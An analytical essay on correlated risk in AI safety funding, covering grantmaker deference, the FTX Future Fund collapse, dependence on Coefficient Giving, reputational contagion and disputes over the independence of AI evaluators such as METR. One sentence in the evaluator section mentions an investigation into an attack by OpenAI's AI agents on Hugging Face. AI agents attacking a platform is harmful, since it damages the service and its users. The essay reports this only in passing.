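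Deference among grantmakers is the closest parallel to imitation among traders. Lewars says smaller funders usually follow the assessments of the dominant ones. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, a former Coefficient Giving employee describes advising grantmakers elsewhere on their decisions as part of the job. In a comment on the forum post *Against philanthropic diversification*, Michael St Jules advises donors to treat a project's rejection by the established funds as a bad sign.

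Each donor who follows this advice may be acting sensibly, since the earlier funder may know something they don't. But copying reduces the number of independent judgements. Suppose three funders would each wrongly reject a good project 30% of the time. If they judge it independently, the chance that all three reject it is 2.7%. If two of them copy the first, the chance is 30%. They may also all withdraw when the first one changes its mind, much as LTCM's imitators tried to leave the same trades at once.

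Deference is useful when a project would do harm. If each of the three funders would wrongly approve a harmful project 30% of the time, the chance that at least one pays for it is 66% when they judge separately and 30% when two copy the first. Lewars considers this higher risk a serious objection to having many independent funders, though he thinks a few who share their assessments could avoid most of it.

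It is unclear how much grantmakers copy each other. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by someone who worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, says one reason for not publishing rejections is the fear of setting off a chain of copied decisions. But it also says that other funders often don't ask whether a project has been rejected before. If so, some of them defer less than Lewars suggests.

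### Where the comparison breaks down

Charities borrow little, which makes them much less fragile than LTCM. A charity that loses a few per cent of its income can usually trim its budget, and savings can keep it running for months after a severe loss. For example, an organisation that spends $100,000 a month and loses a funder who covered 70% of that can last more than eight months on savings of $600,000.

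Layoffs also do not harm other organisations in the way a fire sale does. When a charity lays off researchers, other charities may be able to hire them. The damage is more likely to spread through competition for the remaining donors.

AI safety projects also have no market price. This protects them from one kind of panic, because no falling price can trigger a demand for cash or reveal to everyone at once that an organisation is in trouble. But it also removes a warning, and Apart and the Center for AI Policy appealed for money only weeks before they needed it. A research programme built on a false assumption can look healthy for much longer if its funders share the assumption.

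Charities also have no equivalent of the public authorities that stepped in during 1998 and 2008. A large donor could rescue them, but their donor may have failed too, as happened to the grantees of FTX's foundation in 2022. But without a "too-many-to-fail" guarantee, charities also lack that incentive to take the same risks as their peers.

The last difference may be the most important. An investor usually puts the proceeds of one success into the next bet, so a later loss can destroy earlier gains. A charity's success often lasts. If an advocacy group gets a law passed and then runs out of money, the law remains in force.

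### Does correlation matter if value adds up?

This difference is central to a debate about *Uncorrelated Bets*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The post argues that the movement should sometimes accept a lower expected return in exchange for bets that don't fail together. It compares two imaginary shares. Each year, one has a 95% chance of rising tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while the other is equally likely to double or stay the same. The first has a much higher expected return, but an investor who kept everything in it would have only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century.

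One commenter objected that most altruistic bets don't work like this, because their returns go to the people they help and are not put at risk again. If so, the movement should simply choose the bets with the highest expected value. The arithmetic supports this whenever the total value is the sum of what each project achieves:

expected total value = expected value of project 1 + expected value of project 2 + …

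Correlation doesn't appear in the formula. It changes how widely the total can vary, but not its average.

*Against philanthropic diversification* (JKM, 2022) goes further and concludes that small donors should give everything to one charity if it seems even slightly better than another. Splitting the money makes a donor more certain of having done some good, but reduces the good they can expect to do.

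JKM supports this with a coin-toss example from an academic paper. With no donation, the world scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Charity A adds 10 either way. In one version of the example, Charity B adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will prefer A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 20 or 10, and B with an even chance of 21 or 11, so B is better for everyone except a donor who cares about their own role. By the same reasoning, donors should look for correlation across all the field's projects, including those that others fund. Spreading their own donations may do nothing to reduce that correlation.

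A reply to the objection in *Uncorrelated Bets* is that people and reputation do compound, because good people and a good name attract more of both. To test this with invented figures, suppose a movement splits its resources equally between two projects each year. Each project has a 60% chance of tripling its share and a 40% chance of losing it all, and the movement reinvests everything it has left.

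| After five years | Projects fail separately | Projects fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the movement has anything left | 42% | 8% |
| Expected resources, as a multiple of the start | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Correlation makes the movement far less likely to survive but doesn't change its expected resources, because the movement becomes enormous in the few cases where the correlated projects keep succeeding. Compounding therefore answers the objection only if the first resources also do more good than later ones. If four times the resources did only twice as much good, the expected good after five years would be more than twice as high if the projects failed separately than if they failed together.

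People disagree about how quickly returns diminish. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues that for most causes, twice the money does close to twice the good. Tomasik (2013) agrees for large charities that can easily expand, but recommends spreading donations across small new ones, because their returns diminish sooner and donors learn more by trying several. Apart, whose budget covered eight full-time staff, looks more like a small new charity.

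A small donor can ignore diminishing returns only if other donors behave differently. In a comment on JKM's post, David Manheim points out that if everyone chooses charities in the same way, together they can give the favourite more than it can use well. *Against much financial risk tolerance* makes a similar point about investments. Being a small part of a cause's funding is no reason to take large risks if the other donors will lose money at the same time.

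Reputation can also make correlation matter within a single year. If a scandal at one project makes every other project less effective, the first project's expected value should include that harm. Another commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* doubts that most organisations count it. A third points out that a charity without funding may close, so donors can't return to it when they learn it was the better choice. If many charities close at once, donors lose many of these options together.

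### When one success is enough, and when every project is needed

The objection depends on results adding up, but one project can also substitute for another or need another to succeed. Suppose each of n projects fails with probability p. If one success is enough, the whole effort fails with probability p^n when the projects are independent and p when they are perfectly correlated. If every project must succeed, the whole effort succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n when they are independent and 1 − p when they are perfectly correlated. The table uses three projects that each fail 40% of the time.

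| How results combine | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 94% chance of success | 60% chance of success |
| Results add up | 1.8 successes on average | 1.8 successes on average |
| Every project must succeed | 22% chance of success | 60% chance of success |

Correlation does harm in the first row, makes no difference in the second and helps in the third. Even a donor who is indifferent to risk and cares only about expected value should care about correlation in the first and third rows, because it changes the expected value there.

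Some technical research fits the first row. If several groups work on different ways to make an AI system safe, and one reliable method would be enough, the methods are substitutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) uses this reasoning to defend the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. A grantmaker from Founders Pledge wrote in reply to *Uncorrelated Bets* that its climate team looks for projects that will matter more if others fail, for example by supporting both faster emissions cuts and carbon removal. However, if a method is useful only once it is complete, dividing a small budget among several can leave them all unfinished.

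Policy work often fits the third row. Researchers must develop an idea, someone must turn it into a draft law, and advocates must persuade politicians to pass it. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy argues that ideas don't reach Congress by themselves, and estimates that AI governance has three to five researchers for every advocate. When one stage fails, success at the others may achieve nothing, so it is better for failures to occur in the same attempt than in several different ones.

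Most real efforts mix the two. Suppose success needs at least one of two research groups and at least one of two advocacy groups, and each group fails 40% of the time. If all four are independent, the chance of success is 71%. If the two research groups rely on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, and the two advocacy groups likewise share another, the chance falls to 36%. If each research group instead succeeds or fails together with one advocacy group, and the two pairs are independent, it rises to 84%. On these figures, a donor should worry more about two research groups that rely on the same assumption than about a research group and an advocacy group that rely on the same funder.

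### Ten projects and one shock

The comparisons so far have been between no correlation and perfect correlation. Real projects lie somewhere between. In another invented example, ten projects each fail with probability 30% in an ordinary year. One year in ten brings a shock, such as the loss of a major funder, which raises the probability to 90%. Given the type of year, the projects fail independently. The overall failure rate of each is

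0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 36%

The chance that two particular projects both fail is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 16.2%. If they were independent, it would be 0.36², or about 13%. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single project, 0.36 × 0.64, gives a correlation of only 0.14.

| Outcome | Ten independent projects with 36% failure | Ten projects exposed to the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 6.4 | 6.4 |
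| All ten fail | 0.004% | 3.5% |
| Two or fewer succeed | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| All ten succeed | 1.2% | 2.5% |

All ten projects fail together about 950 times as often as they would if they were independent. The formula for equal bets also understates the danger. By that formula, ten projects with a correlation of 0.14 are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, which would all fail about 1.1% of the time. The true figure is three times as high, because nearly all the joint failures happen in the shock years.

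The last row confirms that correlation helps when every project is needed. The shock is still harmful, because it causes additional failures as well as making failures coincide. Without it, each project would fail only 30% of the time, and all ten would succeed 2.8% of the time.

As with the two investments in the earlier example, the correlation in ordinary years is zero, and a donor with six years of records has about a 53% chance of having seen no shock.

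Adding similar projects gives little protection against total failure. If one success is enough, an eleventh project exposed to the same shock cuts the chance of total failure from 3.5% to 3.1%. That project succeeds 64% of the time, but a project the shock can't affect would give the same protection with a success rate of only 10%. If the unaffected project also succeeded 64% of the time, it would cut the chance of total failure to about 1.3%, almost as much as adding ten more exposed projects. But if results simply add up, the donor should ignore the shock and choose whichever project has the higher success rate.

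## When a major funder collapses

AI safety has already been through something like the shock year in the last example. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund began funding work on humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI risk, mostly with Sam Bankman-Fried's money. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. On 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

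### Money promised and money paid

Published accounts of the FTX Future Fund's size disagree, partly because some count promised money as paid. The fund's June 2022 update listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Reuters, 2023) describes this sum as spent, but *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* (Service, 2022) reports that it was unclear how much of it had reached the recipients.

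Fortune (2022) reported that the total had grown to $160 million by September, including a $7.5 million pledge to the statistics site Our World in Data. The site had reviewed the offer and turned it down, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. The best available figure for the loss comes from one unnamed person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg that about $90 million of its promises would go unpaid. That is more than half of the September total, though the fund may have made further promises after that.

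Outsiders chose most of the fund's AI awards. The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The team hoped that regrantors would find projects its staff had never heard of and make up for the staff's blind spots.

| Who chose the projects | All awards | Total | AI awards | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
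| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $4 million |

The fund rounded its figures, and the AI figures in the last row are its AI total minus the other two rows. Regranting was a sensible protection against errors of judgement, because it made a mistaken view among the staff less likely to keep a good project from getting money. But it gave no protection against the loss of Bankman-Fried's fortune, which paid for every regrantor's grants.

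The fund's 41 largest awards accounted for $109 million, while the 119 smallest, each under $50,000, came to $2 million. Many of the small ones went to students and people changing careers, who are unlikely to have much money in reserve. Another donor could have replaced all of these small awards, nearly half of the fund's total number, for about 2% of its money.

Korbinian Kettnaker's case shows how quickly a lost grant can stop research. He began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 award that had not yet arrived. After FTX failed, his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold and left on 1 February. Reuters found that university projects had been awarded more than $13 million in total, and that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had awards of more than $100,000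 each.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica could no longer count on the remaining two-thirds of a $5 million pandemic-reporting grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

### How the shock reached other projects

Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had no money in FTX. Yet within days of the collapse it paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, which it called "longtermist" work, while it decided how far to raise its standards. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains why they had to rise. Projects that had relied on FTX would now apply to Open Philanthropy, which would have to reject a larger share of applicants. Its own capital had also fallen, and more people were doing longtermist work.

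Most of the fall in Open Philanthropy's capital came before FTX failed. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) puts the fall at about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that it had reached roughly half by the end of 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Meta.

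FTX and Open Philanthropy weakened in the same year partly because both depended on fortunes in technology or crypto, and both kinds of asset were losing value. FTX did not cause most of Open Philanthropy's losses. But the extra competition for grants after FTX collapsed was contagion, because it harmed projects that had never taken FTX's money.

By January 2023, Open Philanthropy had ended the pause and set a new standard for funding grants. Its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then considered how far down the list they could fund each year and still make the available capital last at least 20 to 50 years.

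About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants, by value, would still have qualified. Another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate, and the remaining 30% would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy's best single guess was that 55% would have qualified. On that guess, 45% of the money had gone to work that it would no longer fund, even though the work was no worse than before.

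That figure shows how far the standard moved, but the number of projects that lost funding may have been much smaller. It also combines the effects of FTX's collapse, the fall in assets and the growth of the field. Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, but applicants faced more competition for it. The funder also expected to end support for more projects than usual, but planned to give them time to prepare.

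Smaller funds ran short as well. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, a partly machine-checked reference page, reports monthly funding gaps of about $450,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $550,000 for a related fund that supports effective altruism's infrastructure. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to FTX.

Before it failed, FTX had also influenced Open Philanthropy's choices, even though neither funder had invested in the other. Berger recalls that Open Philanthropy contributed to the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful and led Open Philanthropy to lower its standards. After the collapse, the purchase would no longer have met Open Philanthropy's standards, and it asked the owner, the charity group Effective Ventures, to sell the building.

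### Clawbacks and shared legal entities

Some grantees had received their money but did not know whether they could safely spend it. They feared a clawback, a legal demand to return money to a bankrupt estate. Under US law, such a demand can cover payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, which in FTX's case meant from 13 August 2022. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness group, told Bloomberg that it had not spent the $350,000 it received that August and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from one of the at least 130 companies in the bankruptcy.

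In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from its bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who refused. FTX did not name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen grantees with grants of $100,000 to $2 million each had contacted him, and that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand. FTX had two years from its bankruptcy to file claims, and he could not tell how hard it would pursue smaller claims. A cautious organisation might therefore have to leave a grant untouched for two years even if no claim ever came, which makes savings much less useful as runway when the donor's creditors may demand them back.

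Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that Open Philanthropy could guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing all their grants. One commenter objected that a guarantee could provoke lawsuits, because creditors have little reason to sue a student with no money but more reason if a rich funder has promised to pay. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer guarantees. Instead, it let grantees who wanted to set their FTX money aside apply for new funding.

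Effective Ventures faced a larger problem because it housed several projects inside two linked charities, one British and one American. The projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, to which the Future Fund had awarded $13.9 million, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The two charities settled with FTX's estate for about $26.8 million. According to ChainCatcher's *A charity has agreed to repay approximately $26.8 million in donations*, this was all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The repayment therefore included money received more than 90 days before the bankruptcy.

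The legal structure mattered because projects that share a legal entity can survive a moderate claim against one of them, but a large claim can ruin them all. In a hypothetical example, ten projects have $1 million each, and a bankrupt estate wants back a $3 million grant that one of them has already spent. If each project is a separate charity, that project fails and the other nine lose nothing. If all ten belong to one charity, the claim falls on their combined $10 million. They could share the loss and all survive with 30% less, but a claim of more than $10 million would ruin all ten. This example ignores any legal protection for gifts that donors reserved for a particular project.

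Effective Ventures avoided the worst outcome because it paid the settlement with money from FTX or from donors who gave for that purpose. It then announced that it would turn its projects into independent legal entities over one to two years. After that, a claim against one project should no longer threaten the others' money, though projects that share a donor could still lose that funding at the same time.

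### Why the damage was limited

Open Philanthropy was able to help other funders' grantees because it could keep giving while its assets shrank. It recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. But because its assets had fallen, it gave $350 million to the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell instead of a planned $500 million.

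A funder that spends a small share of its capital each year can absorb a large loss. Open Philanthropy calculated that, with a yearly return of 5% after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital every year would use it up in about 20 years. If half the capital were lost at the start and spending stayed the same, the rest would last more than seven years. The funder would have to adjust eventually, but it could pay next year's grants in full. The Future Fund apparently had no comparable reserve, and at least some of its money came directly from FTX companies.

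During the pause, Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. It also invited applications from FTX grantees in its longtermist areas who were affected by the collapse, including people who had expected money from an FTX grantee. Applicants had to meet the new, higher standard, but Open Philanthropy promised to consider the benefits of continuity. Berger reports that it helped some of these organisations and that the applications led to strong opportunities across its work on catastrophic risks. Other help was more modest. A group called Nonlinear advertised emergency funding for people who had been counting on the Future Fund, and a round of AI safety microgrants had a total budget of $6,000.

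The collapse also gave surviving donors a reason to spend more. Before it, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without that money, its estimate of future funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. When it has no clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done rises with the logarithm of the money spent, which means that

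value of an extra dollar = constant ÷ total funding

When total funding halves, each extra dollar becomes twice as valuable. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy decided to aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. In 1998, many traders had done the opposite, selling as LTCM's trades became more attractive. Open Philanthropy had no lender demanding cash and no clients who could withdraw their money, so it could wait for results. But its grants for catastrophic risks had not grown much by the end of 2023, because it first had to hire more staff.

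Some of the Future Fund's larger grantees are still active. The fund awarded $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and, according to Manifund, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Regranting also survived at Manifund, which was founded in 2023 and lets regrantors make independent decisions. These examples can't show what share of the 262 projects recovered, because projects that ended are harder to find. A student who gives up a research career, for instance, rarely announces it.

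### Dependence on Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder in 2022, survived that year and helped others. If it failed today, the remaining funders would have to replace a funder larger than all of them combined. It mostly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on how to spend its money. It doesn't control that money, so it could lose most of its budget if the couple changed their minds, even if they remained rich.

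Manifund's digest gives rough figures for AI safety funding and for the number of staff who work on it.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Seven smaller funders | $64 million | $80 million | 16 |

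Two of the smaller funders have no forecast for 2026. One way to summarise the figures is to calculate how many funders of equal size would be as concentrated as the real ones:

equivalent number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each funder's share)

The result is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on its largest funder.

Coefficient Giving has publicly asked other donors to join it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, Open Philanthropy was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, while the independent AI Safety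 Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research. Good Ventures also chooses not to fund some work that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and it may be a poor fit for conservative groups working on AI policy. Such groups need other donors even while Good Ventures is healthy.

New donors do not always bring independent judgement. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors in October 2025. By May 2026 it was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some of which could give away billions of dollars, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its staff make up nearly two-thirds of the people listed in Manifund's table. The Future Fund let more than a hundred people choose projects with one man's money, whereas many of today's donors could end up relying on the same few advisers. Longview and the Tactical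 Opportunities Fund advise donors independently, which reduces this risk, although Coefficient Giving refers donors to both.

People disagree about how hard it would be to replace the advisers. Coefficient Giving argues that most of the money donors want to spend on AI safety will stay unspent until a tiny number of qualified people find uses for it. One commenter doubted this because the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that those evaluators mostly choose among applications, which takes far less time and knowledge than identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping to start a new organisation. If so, temporary evaluators could help established projects find new money after a collapse, but they would be less able to replace the advisers who help start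 new ones.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees protect themselves by taking only a minority of their money from any single source. This limits the harm if Good Ventures leaves, but it can increase the harm if a smaller donor does. Suppose a research group has a budget of $4 million and gets half of it from Good Ventures, the most its rule allows. If Good Ventures leaves, the group still has $2 million. If other donors instead withdraw $1 million of their $2 million, the rule allows only $1 million from Good Ventures. The budget again falls to $2 million, although the donors who left had supplied only a quarter of the original budget. The group could avoid losing the second million by suspending its rule during an emergency, as long as Good Ventures was still able and willing to pay.

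## When a scandal or political attack hits the whole movement

FTX's failure left grants unpaid and tied effective altruism to a large fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known supporters, so even organisations that had never taken his money could lose recruits, partners or access to officials. Savings and separate bank accounts give little protection against these losses. The movement's name became a liability again in September 2026, when President Trump's administration attacked effective altruism during a dispute over how fast AI should develop.

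### How blame spreads between organisations

Charities are exposed to guilt by similarity because outsiders seldom know one well enough to judge it on its own record. Suspecting other charities after a scandal at one can be reasonable. In an invented example, a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that aid charities in general have weak oversight. Each charity's chance of a serious scandal in the next few years is 30% if they do and 5% if they don't, so the donor estimates the risk at any one charity as 10%. After a scandal at one of them, the donor should raise the probability of weak oversight to 60%, which doubles the estimated risk at every other charity to 20%. This inference is mistaken when the organisations share a label but don't have the same weakness.

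Overlapping staff and boards give outsiders another reason for suspicion. If a director missed misconduct at one charity, people will wonder what the same director has missed at another. Partners may then withdraw even from an organisation they believe is innocent, because they could lose their own supporters by associating with it. LTCM's trading partners damaged it in a similar way in 1998.

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on such scandals and proposes a general framework for them. The 2018 scandal at Oxfam GB, a large British aid charity whose staff had used prostitutes during a relief mission in Haiti, shows how hard it is to measure how far the damage spreads.

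Oxfam's own losses are fairly clear. It lost as many regular givers in the first six months as it normally would in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). By March its fundraising director assumed that everyone who was going to react had done so, but donors kept leaving in April and May. Its reputation was recovering by July 2019, according to UK Fundraising's *Oxfam* (2019).

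The evidence that other charities suffered is weaker. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes a crisis that quickly spread to other aid organisations, but some of them had problems of their own. Save the Children UK, for instance, faced complaints about the conduct of former senior managers, so being blamed for resembling Oxfam can't explain all its losses.

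Surveys of the public gave different results. Pressat's *New research shows three in ten people now less willing to donate* (2018) describes a poll of just over 1,000 British residents, in which three in ten said they had become less willing to give to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The poll measured stated intentions, not donations. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reports that the share of people who consider charities trustworthy then fell below 50% for the first time. Earlier controversies over fundraising and the charity Kids Company may have contributed to the fall.

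In Australia, an analysis on the Devpolicy Blog found no sign that the scandal had reduced trust in NGOs. In case people hadn't connected Oxfam with the term "NGO", the author gave 500 randomly chosen respondents a question that named Oxfam as an example. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others', though samples of this size could easily miss a change of a few percentage points.

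Scandals may affect people's willingness to give money and time differently. In a study summarised by ERNOP (2026), a European philanthropy research network, the moral seriousness of the wrongdoing significantly affected volunteers' willingness to donate but not their willingness to volunteer. By analogy, a scandal might reduce donations to AI safety before it drove away committed researchers.

### What surveys found after FTX

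Most Americans could not hold FTX's collapse against effective altruism because they had never heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The estimate fell to 1–2% when respondents had to explain what effective altruism meant. An earlier analysis, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, found no dramatic rise in awareness between May 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the collapse.

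Among the few who knew the movement, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on only 1–2% of the sample, about 55 to 110 people, and those who follow financial news may differ from the rest in other ways.

Students also seem to have paid little attention. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a compilation of survey results from 2023, covers interviews on American campuses in the months after the collapse. Of 233 students who had come across effective altruism, between 13 and 18 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried (versions of the post differ). The Centre for Effective Altruism also asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and their average answer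 was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, both to say they had seen no effect. This is weak evidence about recruitment, because organisers may not notice students who stay away.

The damage was much greater inside the movement. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports on members' satisfaction and trust, based on a survey Rethink Priorities ran in December 2022. A comment under the 2023 compilation gives figures for 951 people with satisfaction scores from before and after the collapse. The score fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of those whose score fell lowered it by only one point, so the average across all 951 fell by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

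Trust in leaders also fell. Another commenter on the compilation said that one in three members had substantially lost trust in the leadership. A third commenter thought this might do some good by making people less inclined to defer to a few individuals, which would make their judgements less correlated.

Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. It averaged 6.77 around the end of 2023, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). Other controversies may have contributed to the further drop. The surveys may also understate the harm, since people who left the movement in disgust were less likely to answer.

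The public and students reacted less than many members had feared, but AI safety depends more on the opinions of much smaller groups. One commenter asked about machine-learning researchers, academics and people in the San Francisco technology industry, who are more likely to know the movement and might think much worse of it. Someone replied that they knew of no plans to survey these groups. Someone who had since gathered more data wrote that FTX seemed to mark a "clear and sizable deterioration" across various measures of the movement's health.

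### The White House campaign of 2026

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower AI development because of the risk of catastrophe. Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, a Trump adviser, as calling organisations linked to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for harmful regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's online campaign cast effective altruists as the enemy.

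Later that month, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House circulated inside it. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the adviser portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cult-like group that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also mentions concern for shrimp, the rights of "digital minds" and Bankman-Fried, though it doesn't tie Amodei to them directly. The adviser chose to group these people and causes together, and picked the ones that would most offend a conservative reader. This differs from outsiders hastily judging a group they don't know.

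Some of the links are real. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Amodei has denied being a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruism was not a theme of the company. These statements show a powerful partner keeping its distance from the movement, but Amodei still appeared in the memo.

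The criticism also reached charitable giving. In October, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that a former White House official responded by circulating a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the badness of an adult's death with that of an infant's. The hostility extends beyond Trump's allies. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company who calls the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

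It is too early to say how much harm the campaign has done. White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months before the memo, so the attacks may partly reflect an earlier loss of access. Public worry about AI does not seem to have fallen. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They say that anti-AI feeling appears to have grown since the campaign began, but warnings from AI companies came at about the same time and could explain this. Nolan and Forlini also report a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

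### The dispute over evaluators

Attacks on the movement especially harm organisations whose work depends on a reputation for independence. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally.

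*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails this kind of test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes.

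METR replies on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it openly acknowledges that it uses their models for free. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Another complaint concerned its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

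Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the charge to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He argues that many members share donors and staff with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the charities that set up the industry's inspectors. He considers individuals' good intentions irrelevant, because independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would think.

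People involved in the forum referred Bak-Coleman to its written standard for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks no such standard can stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

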